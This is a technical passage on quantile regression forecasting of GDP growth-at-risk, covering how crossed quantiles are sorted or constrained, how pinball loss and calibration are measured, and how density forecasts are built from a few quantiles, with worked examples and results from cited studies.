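The earlier example, Q(u) = 5{u + sin(2πu)/π}, equals 2.5 at the levels 0.198, 0.5 and 0.802. It is at or below 2.5 for levels up to 0.198 and from 0.5 to 0.802. These two ranges have a total length of 0.5, so rearrangement gives a probability of 50% for an outcome at or below 2.5. Rearrangement changes nothing below 1.96 or above 3.04, where the curve takes each value only once.

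The result is a proper distribution, but the crossing still affects its density. Where the original curve passes through a value three times, the new density is the sum of 1/|Q′(u)| over the three levels. At 2.5, this sum is 0.44. Q′ is zero where the original curve reaches 1.96 and 3.04, so the density has infinite spikes at those values.

Sorting moves every quantile involved in a crossing, including any that were right. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2006), in *Improving Estimates of Monotone Functions by Rearrangement*, proved that it nevertheless does no harm overall. If Q₀ is the true quantile function, then for every p ≥ 1

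∫ |Q*(u) − Q₀(u)|^p du ≤ ∫ |Q̂(u) − Q₀(u)|^p du.

The proof comes down to swapping two values. If v < v′ and t < t′, then matching the smaller with the smaller and the larger with the larger gives

|v − t|^p + |v′ − t′|^p ≤ |v′ − t|^p + |v − t′|^p.

The result holds for any sample size and any estimation method. For finite p above 1, the improvement is strict whenever the fitted curve falls over some range of levels where the true curve rises.

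The inequality applies to the total error over all levels, so the forecast at a single level can get worse. Suppose the true quantiles at 0.05 and 0.25 are 0.5 and 0.7, and the forecasts are again 1.2 and 0.7. Before sorting, the first forecast is 0.7 too high and the second is exactly right. After sorting, they are 0.2 and 0.5 too high. Sorting reduces the sum of squared errors from 0.49 to 0.29 but makes the 0.25-quantile forecast worse.

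### The gain in pinball loss

Nobody observes the true quantiles, so a forecaster cannot compute this improvement. She can compute the improvement in pinball loss, and she can do so before she knows the outcome. Take τ₁ < τ₂ and q₁ > q₂. The loss from the crossed forecasts minus the loss from the sorted ones is

[ρ_τ₂(y − q₂) − ρ_τ₁(y − q₂)] − [ρ_τ₂(y − q₁) − ρ_τ₁(y − q₁)].

For any residual u, ρ_τ₂(u) − ρ_τ₁(u) = (τ₂ − τ₁)u, the identity behind the order of the fitted lines at the sample mean. The difference is therefore

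(τ₂ − τ₁)(y − q₂) − (τ₂ − τ₁)(y − q₁) = (τ₂ − τ₁)(q₁ − q₂).

The reduction in total quantile loss from sorting does not depend on the outcome y. If the forecasts at levels 0.05 and 0.25 are 1.2 and 0.7, the gain is the difference in levels times the difference in forecasts, 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Sorting lowers the total loss from 0.265 to 0.165 if growth is 1%, and from 0.665 to 0.565 if growth is 3%. For any number of levels, the gain is Σ τ_k(q*_k − q_k), where τ_k is the k-th level, q_k is its original forecast and q*_k is the k-th forecast after sorting.

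The result that sorting never raises the total quantile loss assumes equal weights on the levels. When growth is 3%, sorting lowers the loss at level 0.25 by 0.125 and raises the loss at level 0.05 by 0.025, so a forecaster who cares only about growth-at-risk is worse off on that date. With unequal weights, whether sorting raises or lowers the total loss can depend on the outcome.

### Averaging the crossed quantiles

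Isotonic regression replaces the forecasts with the closest set of values, in squared distance, that never falls as the quantile level rises. The usual algorithm averages neighbouring quantiles that are out of order and repeats until none are. For example, it replaces forecasts of 1.2 and 0.7 at adjacent levels with 0.95 at both.

Averaging gives the two levels the same value, so the distribution puts at least 20% of its probability on growth of exactly 0.95%, which makes no sense for a continuous outcome. If growth is below 0.7% or above 1.2%, averaging lowers the equally weighted pinball loss of the crossed forecasts by only 0.05, half as much as sorting does. Averaging lowers the loss more than sorting only if growth is between 0.75% and 1.15%.

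*Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing* compares sorting with isotonic regression on 5,000 simulated samples, which imitate data on the earnings of US Vietnam veterans and non-veterans. For the veterans' quantile function, sorting reduced the largest error by 14% on average and isotonic regression by 13%. For the non-veterans' distribution function, the reductions were 10% and 6%. Isotonic regression flattens falling stretches of the curve, while sorting makes them rise steeply, and true quantile functions are seldom flat.

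### Estimating the levels together

Sorting changes the forecasts but not the coefficients, so the reported slopes no longer produce the issued quantiles. Constrained estimation avoids this mismatch. The method that Bondell, Reich and Wang proposed in 2010 minimises the total pinball loss over all levels, subject to x′β(τ_k) ≥ x′β(τ_{k−1}) for each neighbouring pair. *Fused LASSO as Non-crossing Quantile Regression* (Szendrei, Bhattacharjee and Schaffer, 2024) builds on this method.

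Imposing this at every observation would take one constraint per date and pair. Bondell, Reich and Wang instead rescale each predictor to run from 0 to 1 and impose the order at the worst point of the resulting box. Write γ₀ for the difference between two neighbouring intercepts and γ_j for the difference between the slopes on predictor j. The gap γ₀ + Σγ_j z_j is smallest when z_j is 1 for every predictor with a negative γ_j and 0 for the others. The two quantiles are therefore in order throughout the box exactly when

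γ₀ ≥ Σ max(−γ_j, 0),

which is one constraint per pair. The box contains every combination of values within the predictors' historical ranges, including combinations that never occurred. A new date on which two predictors part company after always moving together therefore causes no crossing.

The constraint does not guarantee that the quantiles stay in order outside the box. The two growth lines from the previous section, −1 − 2x and 2.5 − 0.5x, came from a sample in which the index x ranged from −1.5 to 4. With z = (x + 1.5)/5.5, the gap between them is 1.25 + 8.25z, which is positive for every z from 0 to 1, so the constraint already holds and leaves the lines unchanged. At x = −3, however, the first line is still a full point above the second. The forecaster could extend the box down to x = −4, but the constraint would then change her lines to prevent crossing in conditions she has never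 observed. When the constraint binds, the 5% line may also no longer leave about 5% of the estimation sample beneath it.

Szendrei and colleagues add a tuning parameter α that controls how far from the predictors' means the order must hold. At α = 0 it must hold only at the means, where ordinary quantile regression satisfies it anyway. At α = 1 it must hold throughout the box, and as α grows very large the slopes become equal at every level. If the predictors have mean zero and run from −1 to 1, the constraint becomes

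Σ |γ_j| ≤ γ₀/α.

This is a type of fused shrinkage, which pulls the coefficients at neighbouring levels towards each other. When the levels are close together, the intercept gap γ₀ is small, so their slopes must be nearly equal.

Szendrei and colleagues tried the methods on US growth from 1973 to early 2023, with current growth and the NFCI as predictors. They used 19 levels and rolling windows, the first of which had 50 quarters. They also included a fused lasso, which limits the differences between slopes directly. The table gives the average pinball loss of the out-of-sample forecasts, with equal weights on the levels:

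| Method | One quarter ahead | After sorting | Four quarters ahead | After sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate regressions | 0.916 | 0.909 | 0.559 | 0.554 |
| Constraint with α = 1 | 0.914 | 0.911 | 0.554 | 0.553 |
| Constraint with tuned α | 0.910 | 0.909 | 0.552 | 0.552 |
| Fused lasso | 0.918 | 0.914 | 0.560 | 0.557 |

Sorting changed the loss of the forecasts with α = 1, so some of them must have crossed out of sample despite the constraint. Once sorted, the separate regressions did as well as the best constrained method one quarter ahead and almost as well four quarters ahead. With about 150 forecasts, differences of 0.002 could easily be due to chance. Sorting therefore gave nearly all of the improvement in pinball loss. The tuned constraint had a clearer advantage in the log score, which is higher when the forecast puts more density at the outcome. Four quarters ahead, it scored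 −2.71, against −3.05 for the separate regressions.

The same exercise illustrates why equal weights are needed. When Szendrei and colleagues weighted each level by τ(1 − τ), which gives the middle of the distribution more weight, sorting raised the one-quarter loss of the forecasts with α = 1 from 0.172 to 0.173.

Bayesian methods can use a prior on the coefficients that favours ordered quantiles. In *Joint Quantile Shrinkage*, Kohns and Szendrei (2025) use a prior under which the slopes at each quantile level equal those at the level below plus a random change centred on zero. The slopes can still differ if the data support it, so crossing becomes less likely but remains possible. Kohns and Szendrei do not consider sorting, because they want to interpret the coefficients as well as predict.

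Huber, Poon and Zhu (2026), in *Soft-Noncrossing Bayesian Panel Quantile Regression for Measuring Climate Tail Risk*, combine a hard constraint with a soft one in a model of GDP growth in 33 countries. They scale the predictors to lie between 0 and 1 and require every coefficient of the average country to rise with the level, which keeps that country's quantiles in order. Individual countries may deviate. The prior probability that two of a country's quantiles cross anywhere in the region is at most

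p · exp(−m²/(2p²ν²)),

where p is the number of coefficients and m is the smallest gap between the average country's two quantiles. The quantity ν² is the largest variance, over the coefficients, of the change in a country's deviation from one level to the other. With p = 3 and m = 1, the bound is 1.2% for ν = 0.1. For ν = 0.3 it exceeds 1 and is therefore empty. Huber and colleagues keep sorting as a fallback for any crossings that remain.

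The model's one-quarter-ahead forecasts had about 34% lower tail loss than forecasts from separate quantile regressions for each country. The model also pools information across countries, so this figure does not isolate the benefit of keeping quantiles in order.

### Noise or a wrong model

Whether sorting is enough depends on the population curve, which the fitted curve would approach with unlimited data. *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing* distinguishes two cases. If the population curve rises with the quantile level, crossings come only from sampling noise, and sorting leaves the large-sample distribution of the estimates unchanged, so the usual standard errors and bootstrap remain valid. If the population curve falls somewhere, the sorted forecast approaches a sorted version of the wrong curve as the data grow.

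The two growth lines illustrate the second case. After sorting, the 0.05-quantile and the median move apart again beyond the crossing point, and at x = −4 they are 2.5 points apart. The true distance there is only 0.6 points in the earlier example of a curved relationship. The sorted quantiles are in total no further from the true ones than the crossed quantiles were, but they imply that uncertainty grows as financial conditions loosen further, when in that example it shrinks.

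Researchers disagree about how to respond to crossing. Szendrei and colleagues accept sorting for users who want only a good fit, but prefer joint estimation for those who will interpret the coefficients. Schmidt and Zhu's objection applies to both approaches, since constraining linear quantiles still assumes that straight lines are adequate. The inventors of the sorting method largely share this worry. They call a falling population curve "a rather obvious sign of specification error" and recommend more flexible functions of the predictors.

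They also propose a test in which the forecaster computes a confidence band that covers the whole unsorted curve and rejects the model if the sorted curve leaves the band at any predictor value. The test takes little computation but is conservative, so it will miss some wrong models. In the earnings data, they attributed the crossings for the non-veterans, a sample of about 9,000 men, to sampling error. Even in that sample, the sorted estimates stayed inside the 90% band.

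A forecaster should sort her quantile forecasts before issuing them, because sorting crossed quantiles always lowers the equally weighted loss. But she should record any crossings first, because the sorted forecasts don't show them.

### How sorting changes coverage

Sorting two quantiles changes the hits only when the outcome falls between them. If q₂ < y ≤ q₁, where q₁ is the forecast at the lower level τ₁ and q₂ the forecast at the higher level τ₂, the outcome is a hit at τ₁ and a miss at τ₂ before sorting, and the reverse afterwards. If this happens on a share s of dates, sorting lowers coverage at τ₁ by s and raises it at τ₂ by s. That helps if τ₁ had too many hits and τ₂ too few, but if both had correct coverage, sorting makes both wrong.

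The earlier 0.4- and 0.6-quantile forecasts came from models with different information and crossed although both were exactly right. The outcome falls between the crossed forecasts on about 4.9% of dates, so sorting changes the coverage from 40% and 60% to roughly 35% and 65%. Sorting still lowers the total pinball loss on every date with a crossing.

Ding, Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting*, prove a similar result for a procedure whose purpose is correct coverage. The procedure is the quantile tracker of Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, which adds an offset θ_t to an existing base forecast and adjusts it after every outcome:

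θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η(hit_t − τ),

where η is a positive step size. A hit lowers the offset by η(1 − τ) and a miss raises it by ητ, and these movements balance only if the share of hits is τ. As long as the errors of the base forecast stay within some bound, coverage converges to τ for any sequence of outcomes.

Forecasts for different quantile levels tend to cross when each level has its own tracker. When an outcome falls between two neighbouring forecasts, the lower one moves up and the higher one moves down. This narrows the gap by η(1 − τ₂ + τ₁), which is almost the full step size η if the levels are close. With many levels, most outcomes fall between some neighbouring pair. Ding and colleagues ran separate trackers on one-week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 deaths at 23 levels, and at least one pair crossed at 87% of time steps on average.

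Their counterexample uses the levels 0.5 and 0.75 and a base forecast of zero. With a step size of 1, the trackers go through this cycle:

| Step | 0.5-level forecast | 0.75-level forecast | Outcome | Hit at 0.5 | Hit at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | above both | no | no |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | between | no | yes |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | between | yes | no |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.25 | below both | yes | yes |
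| 5 | 0 | 1 | below both | yes | yes |
| 6 | −0.5 | 0.75 | below both | yes | yes |
| 7 | −1 | 0.5 | between | no | yes |
| 8 | −0.5 | 0.25 | between | no | yes |

Both forecasts then return to zero and the cycle repeats. Over the eight steps they hit four and six times, which is the correct coverage. The forecasts cross only at step 3, but sorting them there swaps the hit and the miss, which changes the long-run coverage to 3/8 and 7/8. Isotonic regression sets both forecasts to 0.75 at that step, so they both hit or both miss, and one of the two levels has the wrong coverage. The sequence is contrived, and it proves only that ordering the forecasts afterwards can destroy the coverage guarantee. More data would not restore it, because the cycle can repeat forever.

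### A tracker for several levels

Ding and colleagues' solution keeps two sets of offsets, a hidden set that may be out of order and an issued set that may not. It requires base forecasts that are already in order, so a forecaster would first sort her regression quantiles. At each date the multi-level tracker works as follows:

1. Add the hidden offsets to the base forecasts.
2. Apply isotonic regression to the result (the projection step) and issue the ordered forecasts.
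3. When the outcome arrives, record the hits of the issued forecasts, and use them to update the hidden offsets by the same rule as before.

Adding up the updates over T dates shows why this works. For each level,

(1/T) Σ (hit_t − τ) = (θ̃₁ − θ̃_{T+1})/(ηT),

where θ̃ is the hidden offset. The left side is the coverage error of the forecasts that users actually received. It goes to zero as long as the hidden offset grows more slowly than T.

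Isotonic regression creates ties, which are a drawback in a density but essential here. Two tied forecasts either both cover the outcome or both miss it, so the update raises the higher level's hidden offset by η(τ₂ − τ₁) relative to the lower one's, which counteracts the crossing. Sorting in step 2 instead of using isotonic regression would leave a gap between the issued forecasts. If outcomes keep landing in that gap, they push the hidden offsets further apart, and Ding and colleagues give an example in which coverage goes to 0 at one level and 1 at the other.

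Their guarantee again requires bounded errors. If no outcome is ever more than R away from a base forecast and the hidden offsets start at zero, the square root of the summed squared coverage errors is at most

√( m/T + 2Rm²/(ηdT) ),

where m is the number of levels and d is the smallest distance from any level to 0 or 1. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the outcomes, but it is very loose. For the growth forecaster's five levels, with R = 10 points and η = 1, it equals √(10,005/T). It falls below 0.05 only after about four million quarters, and after 80 quarters it is 11, which is no constraint on a coverage error. Four-quarter-ahead forecasts also delay the feedback, which loosens it a little more. The guarantee covers only average coverage, so a tracked 0.05-quantile can still be too high for years and too low for years afterwards.

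A larger step size tightens this bound but loosens a second bound, on pinball loss. With a suitably small step, the long-run average loss is no higher than that of the base forecasts or of the best fixed offsets chosen in hindsight.

In practice the tracker corrected coverage far faster than the coverage bound implies. Ding and colleagues applied it to 15 teams' weekly forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in the 50 US states, made one to four weeks ahead, with 68 to 152 weeks of forecasts per team. They measured calibration error as the average absolute difference between coverage and level. Averaged over the states, this error fell for every team at every horizon, in most cases to nearly zero. Pinball loss stayed about the same or fell slightly. Each correction used only earlier outcomes, so the improvement in calibration is out of sample, although calibration is also what the updates are designed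 to correct.

The energy data consist of day-ahead forecasts at 99 quantile levels for 264 wind sites and 226 solar sites in Texas, for every day of 2018. Ding and colleagues ran the tracker separately for each of six hours of the day. At 10 a.m., the original wind forecasts were generally too high and the solar forecasts too narrow, and the tracker brought both close to perfect coverage. Pinball loss never rose substantially, and for solar power it generally fell a good deal because the original forecasts were badly calibrated. The 2 a.m. and 10 p.m. runs don't test the method on solar power, because output and all 99 forecast quantiles are zero at night.

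## Building a density from a few quantiles

Ordered quantiles fix only how much probability lies between them. To turn them into a density, the forecaster must also choose its shape within each interval and beyond the outermost quantiles. This choice affects the density's mean, the estimated risk of extreme outcomes and the results of some tests.

### What five quantiles determine

Suppose that her forecasts for one date are −2, 1, 2.5, 3.5 and 5% growth at the levels 0.05, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.95. Dividing the probability in each interval by its width gives the average density there:

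| Interval | Probability | Width | Average density |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to 1 | 0.20 | 3.0 | 0.067 |
| 1 to 2.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.167 |
| 2.5 to 3.5 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.250 |
| 3.5 to 5 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.133 |

The other 10% of the probability lies in the two tails, half below −2 and half above 5. The tails have no outer limit, so they do not even have an average density. *Quantile Forecast Matching with a Bayesian Quantile Gaussian Process Model* (2025) likewise notes that forecast competitions that collect only quantiles provide no information about the distribution beyond the outermost quantiles.

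Many densities fit these five numbers, and they imply different values for quantities that users ask about. The probability of negative growth can be anywhere from 5% to 25%, depending on how the probability between −2 and 1 is distributed. An even spread gives 18%. The quantiles constrain the mean even less. With an even spread inside each interval, and tails that average −3 and 6, the mean is 2.09%. If the lower tail averages −10 instead, the mean falls to 1.74%. A long enough tail could move the mean to any value without changing any of the five quantiles.

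The average density is also very sensitive to narrow gaps. If the 0.75-quantile were 2.55 instead of 3.5, a quarter of the probability would lie in an interval 0.05 points wide, with an average density of 5, twenty times as high as before. Such a spike may not reflect anything about the economy, because two quantile lines that are about to cross always produce one. If the two quantiles are equal, as they can be after isotonic regression, the density between them is infinite.

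### Difference quotients, interpolation and kernels

The simplest construction uses the average densities, known as difference quotients, directly as the density estimate. Koenker and Xiao do this for a quantile autoregression, at suitably chosen levels. Wide spacing between levels blurs the density's shape, but narrow spacing magnifies estimation error. In the earlier normal example with a standard deviation of 2, the 0.05- and 0.06-quantiles are 0.18 points apart, so the average density between them is 0.056. Underestimating that gap by 0.1 points more than doubles the estimated density.

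Linear interpolation joins the known points of the distribution function with straight lines. Between q_j and q_{j+1} it gives

F(y) = τ_j + (τ_{j+1} − τ_j)(y − q_j)/(q_{j+1} − q_j).

The density then has the same steps as before, and the forecaster still has to add tails. One option is to choose the normal distribution that passes through the two lowest quantiles and use only its lower 5%. For quantiles of −2 and 1, its mean and standard deviation are both 3.09, and the average outcome in the worst 5% of cases is −3.3%. A Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom can pass through the same two points, but its heavier tails lower that average to −4.9%.

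Forecasters can also switch to a tail model before the outermost quantile. *Probabilistic forecasting of weather-driven faults in electricity networks* (2026) interpolates up to a high level and uses a separate distribution for extreme numbers of faults above it. It switches at the level that gave the best out-of-sample forecasts.

Kernel smoothing replaces each point in a sample with a small bell curve and adds up the curves. The points may be draws from an interpolated distribution or the quantile forecasts themselves. If they are the quantile forecasts, their levels should be evenly spaced, because each point normally receives the same weight. With the five forecasts above, equal weights would put a fifth of the probability around −2%, although the forecast probability of growth at or below −2% is only 5%. *Horseshoe Prior Bayesian Quantile Regression* (Kohns and Szendrei, 2020) sorts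 crossed quantiles and smooths them with a kernel before computing log scores.

Smoothing widens the distribution and moves its quantiles, so the density no longer matches the forecasts exactly. It also hides near-crossings. Smoothing with a bell curve whose standard deviation is half a point reduces the spike of 5 in the example to about 0.3.

### The skewed t-distribution

Adrian and colleagues instead fit one smooth curve to the quantiles at each date. They use the skewed t-distribution of Azzalini and Capitanio, whose density is

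f(y) = (2/σ) · t(z; ν) · T( αz√[(ν + 1)/(ν + z²)]; ν + 1 ), with z = (y − μ)/σ.

Here t and T are the density and distribution function of Student's t, and the number after each semicolon is the degrees of freedom. The location μ shifts the curve, and the scale σ stretches it. A lower ν makes the tails heavier. The shape parameter α skews the curve, because the factor T is larger on one side of μ than on the other. When α is zero, T equals one half everywhere and the curve is a Student t-distribution, which approaches a normal distribution as ν grows.

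For each quarter, Adrian and colleagues choose the four parameters that minimise

Σ [q_τ − F⁻¹(τ; μ, σ, α, ν)]², summed over τ = 0.05, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.95,

where q_τ is the regression forecast and F⁻¹ is the quantile function of the skewed t. With as many parameters as quantiles, the curve can often match all four, and it did so on the three dates that they plot. The median is not among the four, so the fitted density can have a different median from the regression. *Modeling tail risks of inflation using unobserved component quantile regressions* (2021) fits the same family to five quantiles, including the median, which generally forces a compromise between them.

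The two steps of this procedure conflict in the tails. The procedure estimates a new ν every quarter, but *Robust Econometrics for Growth-at-Risk*, which Adrian co-wrote, proves that ν must be the same at every value of the predictors if the extreme quantiles are linear in the predictors and the distribution is a skewed t. Suppose the tail were heavier at one value of the index than at another. Because the quantiles are linear, the quantile halfway between those values is the average of the quantiles at each, and far enough into the tail the quantile from the heavier tail dominates that average. Every point in between would therefore have the heavier tail.

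If ν is constant, the average outcome below a quantile approaches ν/(ν − 1) times that quantile far into the tail. For ν = 4 the ratio is 4/3 on every date, so the average adds no information beyond the quantile. This result applies to quantile levels close to zero, and the regressions stop at 0.05, so it matters most for forecasters who extrapolate below 0.05. *Robust Econometrics for Growth-at-Risk* proposes modeling the tail directly, with ν(x) = exp(x′β), using only the most extreme tenth of outcomes on each side.

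### Mitchell, Poon and Zhu's alternative

Mitchell, Poon and Zhu (2024), in *Constructing density forecasts from quantile regressions*, object that the skewed t imposes a single peak on quantiles that came from a flexible method. Their own construction uses straight lines between the quantiles:

1. Estimate quantile regressions at k levels, usually the 19 levels 0.05, 0.10, …, 0.95, and sort the forecasts if they cross.
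2. For each neighbouring pair, draw values evenly between the two quantiles, in proportion to the probability that the pair encloses.
3. Draw the tails from normal distributions, each fitted to the two outermost quantiles on its side.
4. Pool all the draws and treat them as a sample from the forecast distribution.

If the linear model is correct at every quantile level, this distribution approaches the true one as the amount of data and the number of levels grow. *Dynamic Bayesian regression quantile synthesis for forecasting outlook-at-risk* (2026) applies the approach to growth in several countries, with 10,000 draws per forecast.

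Mitchell and colleagues tested the constructions on simulated samples of 100 and 1,000 observations from five known distributions. They used no predictors, only a constant, and repeated each experiment 100 times. The table gives the average Kullback–Leibler distance, which is the expected difference in log score between the true density and the fitted one:

| True distribution | Straight lines, 100 obs. | Skewed t, 100 obs. | Straight lines, 1,000 obs. | Skewed t, 1,000 obs. |
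|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Negatively skewed | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Skewed, heavy tails | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Two peaks | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Three peaks | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The constructions are almost equally accurate when the true density has one peak. When it has several, the skewed t fits poorly, and more data does not help. In the three-peaked case, the straight-line construction also has a small error that remains with more data.

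The skewed t used only four levels, but adding more changed its results little. The straight-line method did much worse with four levels. In the appendix to an earlier version, Mitchell, Poon and Zhu (2023) report a distance of 0.30 for the normal distribution, even with 1,000 observations. The coarse grid alone cannot explain this, because with exact normal quantiles at those four levels and normal tails, the straight-line density is only about 0.02 from the true one. These figures are therefore weak evidence that the method needs many levels.

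Mitchell and colleagues used the same US growth data and predictors as Adrian and colleagues. Over the full sample, 1973 to 2015, the two constructions gave similar means and variances and nearly the same average outcome in the worst 5% of cases. In both, the lower tail moved with financial conditions. The densities differed in skewness and especially in kurtosis, which measures the weight of the tails.

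Part of that difference depends on computing choices. The original code for the skewed t evaluates the density only between −15% and 10% growth. Without those limits, Mitchell and colleagues found far more extreme skewness and kurtosis, which is unsurprising because the kurtosis of a skewed t exists only if ν is above 4. *FARS* (2025) describes an R package for the procedure, with default limits of −10 and 10. Those limits would exclude the second quarter of 2020, when US GDP fell at an annual rate of roughly 30%.

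The next table compares alternative out-of-sample forecasts for 1993 to 2015 with those from the skewed t. A positive difference in log score favours the alternative, as does a continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) ratio below 1. The CRPS is twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels from 0 to 1.

| Construction | Log score difference, one quarter | CRPS ratio, one quarter | Log score difference, one year | CRPS ratio, one year |
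|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | −0.23 | 0.99 | −0.03 | 0.99 |
| Straight lines, Bayesian with shrinkage | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Equal weights, Bayesian | −0.81 | 0.98 | −1.27 | 0.99 |

The shrinkage version pulls the regression coefficients towards zero. The third method gives every quantile forecast equal weight and smooths the result. Mitchell and colleagues emphasise the CRPS, because a few large misses in the 2008 financial crisis dominate the log scores. None of the differences in average score is statistically significant. On this evidence, the straight-line method is about as accurate as the skewed t.

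### Does the growth distribution have several peaks?

For the 2008 crisis, the skewed t gives a density with a long lower tail, whereas the straight-line method gives a multimodal density (one with several peaks). A second peak at negative growth would suggest that the economy might either fall into a separate, much worse state or avoid it, with few outcomes in between.

Mitchell and colleagues have some support for this reading. A test rejected the hypothesis of a single peak far more often when the regressions included the financial index, particularly in recessions. Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone (2021) found a similar pattern with a kernel method that does not rely on quantile regression, and proposed a mechanism in which limits on lenders' borrowing bind only in bad times. *Generative Regression with IQ-BART* (2025) finds several peaks in forecasts of the financial index itself when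 conditions are already tight, but this support is indirect because the outcome is not growth.

Noise can also create peaks, because any narrow gap between two quantiles produces one. In simulations where the true distribution was normal, the test with 19 levels wrongly rejected a single peak in 34% of samples of 25 observations, 12% of samples of 50 and no samples of 250. With 99 levels, the rates were 65%, 32% and zero. Mitchell and colleagues find this reassuring for all but very small samples. But these simulations had no predictors, so every observation informed the same distribution. A forecast for late 2008 relies on the few quarters with comparably tight conditions, where the quantile lines are least precise.

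Out of sample, the peaks are more muted, and the shape of the density often changes quickly even outside recessions. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that this may be because the index is a weak predictor. In *MIDAS-QR with 2-Dimensional Structure* (2024), the horizon at which forecasts for the second quarter of 2008 show several peaks depends on the estimator. Ordinary estimates show them a full quarter ahead, while estimates with a non-crossing constraint show them only about a week before the end of the quarter. Plagborg-Møller and three co-authors (2020) conclude that, for GDP growth, moments other than the mean are poorly estimated. If the data are barely enough to estimate the variance, they are unlikely to be enough to determine the number of peaks. It is therefore plausible that the density had several peaks in 2008, but the straight-line method does not establish this, and the skewed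 t rules it out in advance.

### Testing the density instead of the quantiles

Fitting a skewed t by least squares can hide a quantile crossing. If the forecasts at levels 0.05 and 0.25 are 1.2 and 0.7, no distribution can match both, but the fit still returns a skewed t whose quantiles are in order. The crossing shows up only in the remaining squared error, which must be at least (1.2 − 0.7)²/2 = 0.125. A forecaster who uses this method should record that error along with the parameters.

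The usual density test evaluates the forecast distribution function at each outcome and checks whether the resulting values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. It tests the quantiles and the construction together, so either may cause a rejection. For example, the simulated distribution with two peaks has them at 0 and 1, and its quartiles (the 0.25- and 0.75-quantiles) are 0.13 and 1.06. Any density with those quartiles averages 0.54 between them, but the true density at 0.5 is only 0.09. A curve with one peak cannot reproduce this dip, so with enough outcomes the test will reject it even if all four quantiles are exactly right.

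A density can also pass the test when the regression's quantiles are wrong, because the test uses the quantiles of the fitted curve, which may be better. Suppose the true quantiles at 0.05 and 0.25 are 0.7 and 1.2, but the regression swaps them, so its 0.05-quantile is half a point too high. The fitted curve must put them back in order, which can bring both closer to the truth, and the density may then pass. A pass is also little evidence of the density's finer shape. In the full US sample, the densities with one peak and those with several all passed the same test.

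A forecaster should therefore test the growth-at-risk figure she publishes, whether it comes straight from the regression or is the 0.05-quantile of the fitted density.

### Why log scores depend on the construction

The pinball loss of a quantile forecast depends only on that quantile and the outcome. Moving the τ-quantile by d changes its loss by at most d times the larger of τ and 1 − τ. The log score is the logarithm of the density at the outcome, and that density depends on the gap between adjacent quantiles. If the 0.75-quantile moves from 2.55 to 2.505 while the median stays at 2.5, its pinball loss changes by at most 0.034. But the density between the median and the 0.75-quantile rises tenfold, so the log score rises by 2.3 for an outcome that lies between them both before and after the move.

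The tails matter even more, because log scores fall sharply where the density is close to zero. If growth is −8%, the normal tail fitted to the earlier example gives a log score of −8.5 and the Student t tail gives −6.5. Both forecasts have the same five quantiles, so their pinball loss at those levels is the same.

Mitchell and colleagues' results show the same effect. In their appendix, replacing Student t tails with tails from the Gumbel distribution, a standard model for extremes, raised the average one-quarter-ahead log score from −3.29 to −2.44 but improved the CRPS only from 1.29 to 1.26. They describe their results as robust to the choice of tail, which is fair for the CRPS but not for the log score. Likewise, the equal-weight method in the table above was slightly better than the skewed t on the CRPS but much worse on the log score.

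A higher log score is evidence for the complete density, including its assumed tails. By itself, it is evidence for better quantile regressions only if both forecasts construct the density from the quantiles in the same way.

### Separate horizons and the path of growth

A forecaster can repeat this procedure for each of the next four quarters and obtain four densities, but these do not determine the probability of any event that involves more than one quarter. Suppose that the densities for the next two quarters each give a 20% chance of contraction. With these same densities, the chance that both quarters contract is 4% if the two are independent, 20% if they always contract together and zero if they never do. It is about 9% if growth in the two quarters is jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5.

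*Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) proves the general result that infinitely many joint distributions have the same density for each period but give different probabilities for events along the path. For example, if each quarter's band in a forecast chart holds 90% of the probability, the chance that growth stays inside all four bands can be anywhere from 60% to 90%. Similarly, if growth in each quarter has a standard deviation of 3 points, average growth over the four quarters has a standard deviation of 1.5 points if the quarters are independent and 3 if they move together perfectly.

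To answer such questions, the forecaster has to model how the quarters depend on each other. She can join the separate densities with a copula, a function that describes the dependence and leaves each density unchanged. Or she can simulate whole paths one quarter at a time, as Koenker and Xiao's quantile autoregression allows where its quantiles are in order. Her own regressions also depend on the financial index, so each simulated path needs a future value of the index, which a model of growth alone cannot supply.

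## Calibration at a single quantile level

A forecaster checks calibration by comparing her past forecasts with the outcomes. She first has to decide how strict the check should be, because a forecast can have the right share of outcomes below it and still be useless.

### Coverage, autocalibration and full optimality

Let q_t be the forecast of the τ-quantile that she issues at date t for the outcome y_{t+h}. A hit is an indicator I_{t+h}, equal to 1 if y_{t+h} ≤ q_t and 0 otherwise. Coverage is the share of forecasts with a hit. For a continuous outcome, the three usual standards all concern the probability of a hit:

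- Correct average coverage: P(I_{t+h} = 1) = τ.
- Quantile autocalibration: P(I_{t+h} = 1 | q_t) = τ, whatever the value of the forecast.
- Full optimality: P(I_{t+h} = 1 | F_t) = τ, where F_t is everything the forecaster knew at date t.

Full optimality implies autocalibration, because the forecast is part of the forecaster's information. Autocalibration implies correct average coverage, because if the outcome falls at or below the forecast with probability τ for every value of the forecast, it also does so with probability τ on average. Neither implication holds in reverse.

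The earlier model Y = μ + ε, in which μ and ε are independent standard normal variables, shows the difference. Suppose that the forecaster observes μ before she issues a 0.05-quantile. The table gives the probability of a hit for three forecasts, together with their expected pinball loss:

| Forecast | μ = −1 | μ = 0 | μ = 1 | Average over all μ | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ − 1.645 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.103 |
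| −2.326 | 9.2% | 1.0% | 0.04% | 5% | 0.146 |
| 2μ − 2.326 | 0.04% | 1.0% | 9.2% | 5% | 0.146 |

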